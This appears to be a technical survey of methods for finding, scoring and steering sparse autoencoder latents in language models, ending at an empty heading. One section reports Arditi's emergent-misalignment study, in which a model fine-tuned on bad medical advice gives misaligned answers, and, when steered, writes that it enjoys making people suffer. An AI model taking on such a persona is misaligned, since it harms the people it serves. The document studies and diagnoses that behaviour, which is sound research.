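Neuronpedia lets users search the automatic labels for the latents in Arditi's SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B. A search takes seconds, but some labels are useless. For example, the only label for latent 25228 at layer 11 is "ariant", a fragment of a word. Latent 122548 at layer 15 has two labels, written by different language models. One is "Webpage content" and the other describes the end of a user's message in a chat transcript. Before a user requested the second label, a search for latents that mark conversation turns would have missed this one.

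The example passages can also be misleading. Arditi notes that the Neuronpedia pages linked from the study show only passages from pretraining text. A latent that activates mainly on conversations may therefore appear to represent something else.

### Contrasting prompts

One way to find the latents behind a behaviour is to run the model on text that shows the behaviour and text that doesn't, then rank latents by the difference in their mean activation. The ranking depends on which tokens are compared. When Smith and colleagues looked for harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B, taking each latent's highest activation across the whole prompt generally worked best, though taking its activation at the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well.

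Ranking latents by the difference in their mean activation favours those with large activations. Suppose latent A has an activation of 50 on 10 per cent of the positive examples and 4 per cent of the negative ones, while latent B has an activation of 2 on 90 per cent of the positive examples and is inactive on all the negative ones. The difference in means is 3 for A and 1.8 for B, so A ranks higher, although B separates the examples far better. Ranking by how often each latent is active puts B first.

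*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) measures how much a latent's activity reveals about which of two datasets a token came from. A latent that is active on 50 per cent of tokens in one dataset and 10 per cent in the other provides about 0.15 bits. If the rates are 40 per cent and zero, the difference between them is the same, but the latent provides about 0.24 bits because any activity identifies the dataset.

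None of these scores reliably ranks the best latents for steering first. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared four of them on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B: difference in means, difference in frequency, a combination of both, and mutual information with the model's behaviour. They steered with the 100 to 1,500 highest-scoring latents at once, and steering did not keep improving as they added more, whichever score they used. They also kept the top 50 latents and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these partly random sets steered Gemma 2 2B better than the top 100.

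Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to feature splitting. When several latents share a concept, one may be very active on the examples and rank high while others with similar decoder directions rank low. They address this by adding latents similar to the high-ranking ones, giving less weight to those that are less similar. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised success rates slightly, by between 0.02 and 4.2 percentage points across twelve combinations of score and task, and by 1.2 points or less in ten of them.

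### Gradient attribution

Gradients measure something closer to what an editor wants to know, namely how much the output would change if a latent's value changed. This requires a number that stands for the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a compliant answer. A backward pass gives the gradient $g_t$ of that number with respect to the residual stream at every token $t$. The predicted effect of ablating latent $i$ is

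$$-\sum_t f_i(x_t)\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

Suppose the latent is active on two tokens. On the first, its value is 3 and $d_i \cdot g_t$ is 0.2, so removing it lowers the output by 0.6. On the second, its value is 1 and the dot product is −0.1, so removing it raises the output by 0.1. The total predicted change is −0.5. One backward pass per prompt is enough for every latent in the SAE, because they all share the same gradient and differ only in $f_i$ and $d_i$. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) calls the average of this prediction over prompts the intervention attribution.

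The prediction treats the rest of the model as linear, so it is most accurate for small edits. It is best for narrowing thousands of latents to a few dozen, which can then be tested with real edits.

### Detecting a concept and promoting it

Labels and contrasting prompts both depend on when a latent is active. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that detect a concept in the input from latents that promote it in the output, and scores each latent on both.

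Both scores use the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into token scores directly to the latent's decoder direction. The 20 tokens with the highest scores form a list $L$ of what the latent should promote. The input score compares this list with the set $T$ of tokens on which the latent is most active, taken from 20 to 100 sentences:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{\text{number of tokens in both } T \text{ and } L}{\text{number of tokens in } T}$$

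For the output score, Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the largest activation of any latent. They find the token from $L$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

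where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If steering makes "hair" the most likely next token with a probability of 0.8, and no token on the list is likely otherwise, the output score is about 0.8. Since $P_{\text{normal}}$ is close to zero on a neutral prompt, one run per latent is enough.

In Gemma 2, a latent at layer 8 is most active on forms of the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering has no visible effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of forms of "hair". Steering with this latent at the right strength makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

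Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the SAEs with 16,384 latents. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in between both scores were low. Only a few latents scored high on both, and those may be worse for steering than their output scores suggest. For example, one whose top token is "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over.

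To test whether the output score predicts steering, Arad and colleagues counted how many tokens from a latent's list appeared in each steered text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents, and it rose to 1.1 to 1.4 when they removed those with an output score below 0.9. Removing the same number of latents at random did not significantly raise the average. This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

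A test on AxBench, a benchmark for steering, avoids this problem because a language model judges whether the text contains the concept. It also judges whether the text is fluent and follows the instruction, and the combined score runs from 0 to 2. Arad and colleagues steered the 9B chat model with latents that the benchmark had already paired with concepts:

| Latents used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
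|---|---|---|
| Score published with the benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Their claim of a two- to threefold improvement compares the filtered results with the published ones. Much of that gap existed before filtering and may come from different test instructions or a different judge. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the filter raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. These gains are good evidence that the output score predicts which latents steer well. However, each latent was paired with a concept, so the filter also removed concepts, and someone who needs a particular concept may find that its only known latent fails the filter.

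The output score takes about six seconds per latent to compute on one A40 graphics card. Scoring all 16,384 latents of a narrow SAE would take about 27 hours, and scoring 131,072 would take nine days, so shortlisting candidates first makes sense. The output score also works better for topics than for ways of speaking. Sarcasm has no short list of typical words, so a latent that makes a model sarcastic could have an output score near zero.

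### Matching latents to tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen use text that people have labelled, so they don't need a language model to guess what a latent means. They recorded the activations of the Gemma 2 9B chat model on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports. For each post they computed the share of tokens on which a latent was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, the latent counted as predicting a tag, such as "baseball". They tried thresholds from 5 to 95 per cent and kept the best one for each pair of latent and tag.

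An ordinary F1 score would make common tags look easier to detect. Suppose a latent finds 60 per cent of the posts with a tag and wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of the others. Its F1 score is 0.60 if 1 per cent of posts have the tag and 0.73 if 10 per cent do, although the latent is equally good in both cases. The calibrated F1 score corrects this by reweighting the false positives:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN} \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

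Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is the share assumed for every tag when computing the score, regardless of its actual share. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. The latent in the example then scores 0.21 in both cases.

Such a low $\pi_0$ penalises false positives heavily, which favours high thresholds. Jørgensen and Hansen think this helps because people leave out tags more often than they add wrong ones. For example, a post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe in passing without having a "Europe" tag. A high threshold counts only posts in which the topic keeps coming up.

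They then filter the pairs in three steps:

1. Drop tags with too few posts, using a threshold of 50.
2. Drop latents with an output score below 0.001.
3. Keep the 50 pairs with the highest calibrated F1.

They tuned these settings on layer 32 and seven of the forums, and kept layer 17 and the other four forums for testing. To check the labels, they steered the model with each latent on 20 instructions, at strengths from 100 to 575. They used some of the responses to choose the strength and scored the others. The selected latents steered almost as well as a fine-tuning baseline.

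Removing the output-score filter lowered performance only modestly, which surprised Jørgensen and Hansen because the rest of the pipeline uses only correlations. The result also seems to conflict with the large effect that Arad and colleagues found at layer 20. This may be because the pipeline already tends to select latents that stay active through a whole post about a topic. Such a latent may well influence the next words, whereas a latent for one word, like "primary", would rarely pass the frequency threshold.

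The pipeline would work on Qwen2.5 without changes. It took less than 24 hours on one H100 node for most forums. But forum tags describe topics, so someone interested in refusal or flattery would need thousands of texts labelled for that behaviour.

### "Misaligned persona" latents in Qwen2.5 7B

Arditi's study combines several of these methods on Qwen2.5 to study emergent misalignment, a behaviour that has no obvious keywords. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, models fine-tuned only to write insecure code sometimes talk about taking over the world. OpenAI had used an SAE to study this in GPT-4o and found a "misaligned persona" latent. Arditi was already working on a similar idea, and presents the results as a partial replication on open-weight models.

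Arditi fine-tuned the Qwen2.5 7B chat model on bad medical advice, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same medical questions. At the last token before the reply, the difference between their mean activations is a vector

$$\delta = \bar{x}_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar{x}_{\text{original}}$$

Arditi ranked all 131,072 latents by the cosine similarity between $\delta$ and their decoder directions, and kept the top 200. OpenAI had ranked latents by the change in their average activation over the whole prompt. The two rankings can differ. If fine-tuning raises a latent's pre-activation from 0.1 to 0.4 and its threshold is 0.5, its activation is zero before and after, but the shift still contributes to the cosine similarity.

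To find out which of the 200 latents affect behaviour, Arditi wrote 32 questions with one harmful and one harmless option, such as whether to return a lost wallet or keep the cash. Arditi then steered with each latent at a range of strengths and recorded how much the probability of the harmful answer changed. The test excluded strengths that pushed the combined probability of the two answer letters below 0.5, because the model was then no longer answering the question. The latents with the largest effects were concentrated around layers 11 to 15.

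At layer 15, Arditi picked ten latents by hand, using these effects and descriptions written by Claude:

| Latent | Cosine similarity | What activates it, according to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 94077 | 0.141 | sarcasm and mock enthusiasm |
| 31258 | 0.117 | sarcastic or dismissive remarks |
| 82558 | 0.101 | prejudice against marginalised groups |
| 59390 | 0.094 | mischievous characters |
| 129593 | 0.087 | graphic violence and torture |
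| 89766 | 0.083 | fictional villains |
| 16069 | 0.082 | hopelessness |
| 42229 | 0.082 | requests to glorify harmful people or acts |
| 20453 | 0.081 | denial of climate change |
| 85078 | 0.077 | code injection attacks |

The similarities are small. Even the highest, 0.141, accounts for only about 2 per cent of the squared length of $\delta$. Among 131,072 random directions in 3,584 dimensions, we would expect the best match to reach about 0.075, so the lowest entries in the table are barely above chance by that standard. The ranking alone is poor evidence for those entries, so the steering test is important.

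Steering also revealed more than the descriptions did. Latent 129593 is active on text about cruelty and seemed to detect that subject, but raising it changed the character the model was playing. When Arditi raised it and asked the model what it would do as ruler of the world, the model wrote that it enjoyed making people suffer.

Arditi then ablated all ten latents in the fine-tuned model and generated 64 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. Ablation significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers, as graded by GPT-4o mini, and the answers stayed coherent. Some misalignment remained, so these latents don't fully explain the behaviour. Arditi also repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. Of the top 200 latents, 158 appeared in all three runs, and nine of the ten in the table appeared in at least two.

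A latent that only makes the letter A more likely could score well on the two-option questions, as Arditi acknowledges. Fine-tuning on good medical advice also strengthened many of the misalignment latents, though usually less, so part of the change may come from fine-tuning of any kind. The study doesn't report ablating ten random latents for comparison.

Looking only at the latents that fine-tuning strengthened may also miss part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined 1,000 latents and found some that seemed to protect against misalignment, including several related to answering questions or giving advice. If fine-tuning weakens latents like these in Qwen2.5, they would be at the bottom of Arditi's ranking. Checking both ends of the ranking requires no extra computation.

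### When the data is at fault

A latent can separate two sets of prompts perfectly yet have nothing to do with the behaviour. When Smith and colleagues first compared harmful prompts from HarmBench with ordinary ones from Alpaca, one of the latents that best separated them seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. Raising or ablating this latent would hardly have affected how the model treats harmful requests.

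They also found other differences in formatting, such as prompts that end in brackets, and removed them before training the classifiers described earlier. A linear probe would probably have learned the same accidental patterns, but they are harder to notice in a list of 3,584 weights than in a latent with readable examples. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have caught the error with probes alone unless they had read through the data. But they point out that Kantamneni and colleagues did something similar without an SAE, by reading the pretraining passages that a linear probe scored highest.

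The contrast method can reveal flaws in the prompts even when it finds no latent worth editing. Because these flaws are in the data, one model can be used to check prompts meant for another. Someone preparing contrasting prompts for Qwen2.5, which has fewer good SAEs, could first run them through Gemma 2 and inspect the latents that differ most.

### What discovery scores identify

Clean data does not fully solve the problem. Guo and colleagues argue that no score computed only from activations and outputs on ordinary prompts can in general determine what an edit will do. Suppose activations have two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero on every prompt. The formulas $x_1$ and $x_1 + 5x_2$ then fit the outputs equally well, but adding (0, 1) to the activation changes the output by 0 under the first and by 5 under the second. More prompts help only if they make the activations vary in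 the direction of the edit.

Correlations between concepts cause errors too. If two latents always rise and fall together but only the second affects the output, a regression on the first will give it a large coefficient, even though editing it alone doesn't change the output. This problem is likely when latents split a concept between them.

Guo and colleagues measured these errors on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, but not on any Qwen model. Their eleven tasks include naming capitals, finding antonyms and simple arithmetic, and the output is the log-probability of the correct answer. For each latent, a linear probe estimates how much the output rises as the activation at the last token moves along the latent's direction. For the latents with the largest coefficients, they compared the coefficients with the actual effect of steering in small steps. In a separate test, they ablated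 single latents and checked whether the output moved in the predicted direction.

| Model | Size of the coefficient relative to the real effect (median) | Correct sign, probe | Correct sign, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 130 times | 21% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 270 times | 22% | 91% |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 400 times | 17% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 300 times | 35% | 97% |

The probe was therefore wrong about the sign in 65 to 83 per cent of ablations. This is worse than chance only because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no effect for a latent that is active only earlier in the prompt. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the gradient predicted a non-negligible effect for roughly a third of the latents chosen by one discovery method, while the probe predicted almost none, nearly always for this reason.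 Probes that average over all tokens mostly avoid this problem but still overstate the effects.

The discovery method, FDFI, scores latents by importance while allowing for correlations between them. Guo and colleagues illustrate its limits with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", to which Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though ablating the top-ranked latent changed the activations four times as much. They chose this example after seeing the results, so it does not show how often this happens.

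Gradients were better for choosing latents, but they often missed the most effective one. Guo and colleagues raised each candidate by its highest observed activation and checked which method had ranked the most effective latent first. Across the four models, gradients ranked it first in 16 of 28 cases, FDFI in three and probe coefficients in one. When the latents were raised by five times as much, the real effect of most of them differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half. For strong steering, gradients are therefore useful for finding latents to try, but not for deciding how strongly to set them.

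They also used each method to choose up to ten latents per task and ablated them on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or probe coefficient in every combination of model and task, and larger effects than those chosen by difference in means in most combinations. On Gemma 2 2B, however, the FDFI sets had larger effects on average.

This is consistent with the results of Jørgensen and Hansen, whose pipeline relies on correlations and still finds latents that steer well. They used correlations only to choose candidates, then tested each one at many strengths. It would be a mistake to treat the size of a correlation as a forecast of the edit's effect. The tasks also differ, because Jørgensen and Hansen add a topic to a free-form answer, where many words can count as success, while Guo and colleagues measure the probability of one answer.

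### Held-out prompts and matched random latents

Picking the latent with the largest measured effect from many candidates exaggerates its effect. Suppose that 200 latents have no effect, and that random variation between prompts gives each measured effect a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the 200 will appear to change the behaviour by about 2.7 points, but its average effect on new prompts will be zero. So the prompts used to choose a latent and its strength can't also be used to measure how well it works.

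At least some held-out prompts need to come from another source, with different wording and formatting, because a random split of one dataset leaves the same spurious patterns in both halves. If only the harmless prompts contain questions, for example, a latent that fires on question marks will pass the test. For two-option questions, it also helps to swap the order of the options, so that a latent that only promotes the letter A shows no consistent effect.

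Editing random latents shows how much effect any edit of the same size would have. The random latents need to match the chosen one, because most latents in an SAE are inactive on a given prompt and ablating them changes nothing, so any active latent would look important by comparison. For ablation, they should come from the same layer and be active about as often and as strongly on the test prompts. For steering, the added vectors should have the same length. An editor who has chosen ten latents together should compare them with random groups of ten.

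If none of 100 matched random latents has as large an effect as the chosen latent, chance is an unlikely explanation. If 20 do, the edit may be working only because it disturbs the model, in which case the latent's label doesn't explain the effect.

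## Editing activations through the autoencoder

An edit through an SAE changes the activation at one layer while the model runs, and later layers compute from the changed activation. If the edit adds the reconstruction error back, it moves the activation only along the chosen latent's decoder direction, however poor the reconstruction is. Otherwise, it also removes the error from the activation at every edited token, which is often a larger change than the intended one.

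### Four edits

In the formulas below, $f_i$ is the current value of latent $i$ on a token, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $x'$ is the edited activation. Decoder directions have length 1, as in Gemma Scope.

The simplest edit adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

To steer a model with an SAE latent, the editor multiplies the latent's decoder direction by a chosen strength $\alpha$ and adds the result to the residual stream at one layer, usually on many tokens. This edit doesn't use the encoder. A negative $\alpha$ steers the model away from the latent's concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma 2 this way in *AxBench*. *SAIF* (2025) describes a variant that adds the scaled direction to the SAE's output instead of to the original activation.

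Clamping sets the latent to a chosen value $a$. Jørgensen and Hansen do this in five steps:

1. Encode the activation $x$ to get the value of every latent.
2. Decode these values to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and compute the error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Replace the value of latent $i$ with $a$, and leave the other latents alone.
4. Decode the edited values.
5. Add $e$ to the result and pass the sum to the next layer.

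Ablation is clamping with $a = 0$. Splicing in an edited reconstruction follows the same steps but leaves out the error $e$. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats adding $e$ as optional, but including or omitting it can matter more than the value of $a$.

### Why the reconstruction error cancels

Changing one latent from $f_i$ to $a$ shifts the reconstruction by $(a - f_i)\,d_i$. Adding the error then gives

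$$x' = \hat{x} + (a - f_i)\,d_i + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (a - f_i)\,d_i$$

The reconstruction is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, including the decoder bias and the contributions of all the other latents. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the activation was (1.3, 1.5) and a latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) was active at 2. Clamping the latent to 5 changes the reconstruction from (1.2, 1.6) to (3, 4). Adding the error of (0.1, −0.1) gives (3.1, 3.9), which equals the original activation plus 3 × (0.6, 0.8).

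Clamping with the error added back is therefore the same as adding the latent's decoder direction multiplied by $a - f_i$, so the code doesn't have to run the decoder. For a JumpReLU SAE, it needs only the latent's encoder row, bias, threshold and decoder direction. For a TopK SAE, it still needs the whole encoder, as Wu and colleagues note, because whether one latent is active depends on the others. The formula also gives a quick way to test the code, because clamping a latent to its current value should leave the model's output unchanged, apart from rounding.

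Without the error, the result is

$$x' = \hat{x} + (a - f_i)\,d_i = x + (a - f_i)\,d_i - e$$

Every edited token now loses its full reconstruction error. Suppose an activation has a norm of 100 after subtracting the mean activation, and the SAE has an FVU of 0.2. The squared error is 0.2 × 100² = 2,000, so the error has a norm of about 45. If the intended edit has a norm of 20, the error is more than twice as large. If the error and the edit are at right angles, the total change has a norm of 49, and its cosine similarity with the intended edit is 0.41. The FVU would have to be 0.04 for the error to be as small as the edit.

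The imbalance is worst for ablation. If a latent is active on 1 per cent of tokens, ablating it should change nothing on the other 99 per cent, but splicing in the edited reconstruction removes the error from the activations at every token.

Delta loss is a better guide to the harm done by reconstruction error than the error's norm, because some of the error may lie along directions that later layers hardly use. Adding the error back is the better default for ordinary editing, but splicing is useful for testing whether the latents alone can support a behaviour.

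### What adding the error back does not repair

The edit is now exactly a step along $d_i$, so it changes whatever that direction represents. If training has mixed a second concept into the latent, which can happen when L0 is too low, the edit changes both concepts. The cancellation doesn't prevent this, because the fault is in $d_i$ itself, which the edit still uses.

Part of the concept may also be in other latents or in the reconstruction error. Ablating one latent does not remove that part, and adding the error back keeps any of the concept it contains.

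Moving an activation along one direction also changes its projection on any direction that overlaps with the first. A step of length 20 changes that projection by 20 times the cosine similarity of the two directions, or 6 if the similarity is 0.3. Later layers that use the second direction may respond to this change, even though the editor did not edit its latent.

Finally, encoding the edited activation again need not return the value that was set. If $z_i$ is the latent's original pre-activation and $w_i$ is its encoder row, the new pre-activation is

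$$z_i' = z_i + (a - f_i)\,(w_i \cdot d_i)$$

Suppose the latent is active at 2, its threshold is 0.5, and $w_i \cdot d_i$ is 0.7. Ablating it lowers the pre-activation to 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, which is still above the threshold, so encoding the edited activation again would give 0.6 instead of 0. Even if $w_i \cdot d_i$ is exactly 1, an inactive latent with a pre-activation of −3 would encode to 2 after being clamped to 5, because the edit is computed from the latent's activation of 0 and so adds only 5 to the pre-activation.

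The later layers process the activation and never receive the latent's value, so this mismatch doesn't prove that the edit failed, but it matters when checking an edit by running the SAE again. Other latents can also change, since their encoder rows may overlap with $d_i$. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) added latent directions and counted how many previously active latents became inactive. With Gemma SAEs, this happened mainly with positive steps, in early and middle layers. Interference between latents could partly explain the result, though the paper calls this speculative. Other models gave qualitatively different results.

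### Running a steering vector through the encoder

Some edits start with a steering vector instead of a latent, often made by averaging the difference in activations between prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that don't. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that running this vector through an SAE gives a misleading picture of which latents it consists of.

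Their main example was corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They used 290 multiple-choice questions about changes to the model, such as making it give less help to users who don't pay. They ran each question through the Gemma 2 2B chat model twice, once with each answer attached, and averaged the differences between the activations at the answer to get a vector. They then encoded this vector, and a vector of zeros for comparison, with a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 14 that has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 173.

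| Latent | Value for the corrigibility vector | Value for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not among the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The zero vector contains no concepts, so all its values come from the encoder bias. The two lists are nearly the same, which means most of the corrigibility vector's apparent decomposition comes from the bias too. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test on vectors for six other behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, and latents 4888 and 15603 came first and second every time.

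The encoder bias dominates partly because steering vectors are far shorter than the activations the SAE trained on. Making them longer does not solve the problem, because they also lack a component that ordinary activations share. On random text, activations are strongly negative in the direction of latent 4888. The SAE has learned an encoder bias of 86.20 to offset this, so the latent usually stays close to zero. Subtracting one activation from another to make a steering vector removes the shared component, leaving the bias with nothing to offset.

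The other problem is that a steering vector can work partly by reducing a concept, which an SAE can't represent because its latents can't be negative. Of the latents active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2 per cent were more active on the negative prompts. For each of the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 latents with the largest differences in activation had negative differences.

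An SAE can also represent a vector's negative components as positive values on the wrong latents. Latent 14004 is strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so the vector should lower it. Its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of latent 3517, which is rarely active on either kind of prompt. Lowering latent 14004 is therefore similar to raising latent 3517, and the SAE gives latent 3517 a positive value when it decomposes the vector. Mayne and colleagues suggest that both interpretations could be valid, depending on which activation the vector is added to.

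They propose encoding the activations before subtracting them. For a positive prompt $x^+$ and a negative prompt $x^-$, with errors $e^+$ and $e^-$, the decomposition is

$$x^+ - x^- = \sum_i \left(f_i(x^+) - f_i(x^-)\right) d_i + (e^+ - e^-)$$

Both inputs are now ordinary activations, the decoder biases cancel, and the coefficients can be negative. However, each pair of prompts contributes two reconstruction errors. Averaging over many pairs reduces the random part of these errors, but not any part that differs consistently between the two kinds of prompt. Mayne and colleagues left testing this method to later work.

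Arditi ranked Qwen2.5 latents by comparing their decoder directions directly with the difference between two models, which avoids the encoder bias. But this method could still rank a latent highly because the difference vector lowers an opposite latent, as with latents 3517 and 14004.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a small SAE on steering vectors, with no decoder bias and without subtracting their mean. Steering vectors are then the kind of input the SAE was trained on. The weights on the SAE's directions still can't be negative, but a direction learned from steering vectors can represent a decrease in something.

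Editing with latents chosen from a faulty decomposition of a steering vector is risky. The faulty decomposition doesn't affect edits that use the original vector, because adding that vector to an activation doesn't involve an SAE.

### Choosing the layer

Mayne and colleagues compared the layers of Gemma 2 2B by adding the corrigibility vector at multiples from −1.5 to 1.5. On held-out questions, they measured how quickly the gap between the two answers' scores changed as the multiple rose. The effect was largest in the middle layers and peaked at layer 14 of 26.

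The best layers for editing single latents may be later. Arad and colleagues found that latents that directly promoted particular words were concentrated in the last third of Gemma 2. A topic with typical vocabulary may therefore be easier to add late, while a broader behaviour may need a middle layer, with more of the model's computation still to come. The limited evidence from Qwen2.5 fits this, since Arditi's most effective latents for misalignment in the 7B chat model were around layers 11 to 15 of 28.

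The layer also affects how hard it is to find a good strength. In AxBench, stronger edits always made Gemma 2 worse at following the instruction. At later layers, they also steadily increased the presence of the target concept, but at earlier layers the concept first grew stronger and then faded. An edit that does nothing useful at an early layer may therefore be too strong rather than too weak. A fair comparison between layers uses the best strength for each one, particularly because their activations differ so much in size.

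### Choosing the tokens

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, edited activations only at the last token of the prompt. They asked the Gemma 2 9B chat model which of two objects was more like a third, so the answer came immediately after that token. For longer answers, researchers usually edit activations at the generated tokens as well. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the latent on every token, including the beginning-of-sequence token. Including that token is questionable because Gemma Scope's SAEs were not trained on it. The latent's value there may be meaningless, and so may the size of the change that clamping makes.

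In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested whether an edit has to act on every token. They combined the directions of ten latents into one vector and added it to a random share of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. In another version, they chose a random share of the texts and added the vector to a block of tokens at the start of each. A classifier then scored the output for toxicity or fear.

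| Tokens edited | Share of generated tokens actually edited | Fall in toxicity | Rise in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| random half | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| random nine tenths | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| first 64, in nine texts out of ten | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |

Editing half the tokens instead of nine tenths kept 90 per cent of the effect on toxicity but only 43 per cent of the effect on fear. Editing the first 64 tokens did about as well as editing a random half. In the toxicity task, the text became less fluent and more repetitive as the share of edited tokens rose.

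Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that editing every token is largely unnecessary. That seems right for toxicity on this model but too strong a conclusion for fear. They also found that the best strength rises as the share of edited tokens falls, so frequency and strength can partly replace each other. A weaker edit on every token might preserve fluency equally well, so it would be a useful comparison for anyone editing only some tokens. According to an appendix, their SAE is at the MLP of one layer, so the numbers may not carry over to residual-stream SAEs.

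### Choosing the strength

A steering strength is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the activations. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured a mean activation norm of 772 at layer 20 of the Gemma 2 2B chat model, 1,577 at the same layer of Qwen3 1.7B, and 35 at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. A step of 50 would be about 6 per cent of the mean norm in Gemma 2 but 143 per cent in Llama. They tested strengths of up to 400 in Gemma 2, or 52 per cent of the mean norm.

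The norm should be measured on the kind of tokens that the edit will change. The figure for Qwen3 is an average over prompt tokens, including the chat format, while tokens in the model's responses had a mean norm of only about 840. A step of 1,000 is 63 per cent of the mean norm for prompt tokens and 119 per cent of that for response tokens. The norm should be measured separately for Qwen2.5, excluding any extreme activations at the first token.

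Wu and colleagues instead set the strength to a factor times the highest activation that Neuronpedia lists for the latent. This adjusts for the latents' different natural ranges. The step can still be large compared with the activation being edited, so it makes sense to check its size against both the latent's maximum and that activation.

Editing several latents at once makes the step longer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen raised three Gemma 2 latents by 200 each. The latents' directions were nearly perpendicular, so the total step was about 345 long (200 × √3). It would have been 600 if the directions had been the same.

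Adding a fixed multiple of a latent's direction changes every token equally, while clamping the latent changes each token by a different amount. Suppose a latent has values of 0, 30 and 60 on three tokens. Adding 40 times its direction makes the same change to all three. Clamping the latent to 40 adds 40, 10 and −20 times the direction, so it weakens the concept where it was already strong. To avoid lowering the latent, an editor can clamp it to 40 or its current value, whichever is larger. For suppression, ablation changes only the tokens where the latent is active. A fixed negative step also changes the others, which may still be useful if absorption or a high threshold keeps the latent at zero on some tokens where the concept is present.

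Another input-dependent edit controls the activation's projection on the direction instead of the latent's value. Eshraghi and colleagues limit this projection to between 0 and 40 after steering. If the direction has length 1, the projection then has exactly the intended value, which clamping a latent doesn't guarantee. But the projection includes everything along the direction, even the component that ordinary activations share. For a latent like 4888 in Mayne and colleagues' example, the projection is strongly negative on ordinary text, so raising it to zero would probably be a large edit on almost every token.

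Eshraghi and colleagues also rescale each edited activation to its original norm. Suppose the original norm is 100 and the edit adds a step of length 50 at right angles to the activation. The sum has a norm of 112, so rescaling shrinks everything by about 11 per cent, including concepts the edit was not meant to change, and the edit is no longer a step along one direction. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, rescaling, limiting the projection and penalising repeated words together reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to about a third. The test switched on all three at once, so it doesn't show how much rescaling contributed.

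The last step is to try a range of strengths on one set of prompts and test the chosen one on another. Studdiford and colleagues chose a strength of 50 after searching on 250 prompts. Wu and colleagues tried 14 factors for each concept, using five instructions to choose the factor and five others to score it. With so few instructions, the choice between neighbouring factors may often be due to chance. Jørgensen and Hansen repeatedly divided their responses into four parts, choosing the strength on three and scoring it on the fourth. They chose a separate strength for each latent because they did not expect one value to suit all of them.

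### Edits that are too weak or too strong

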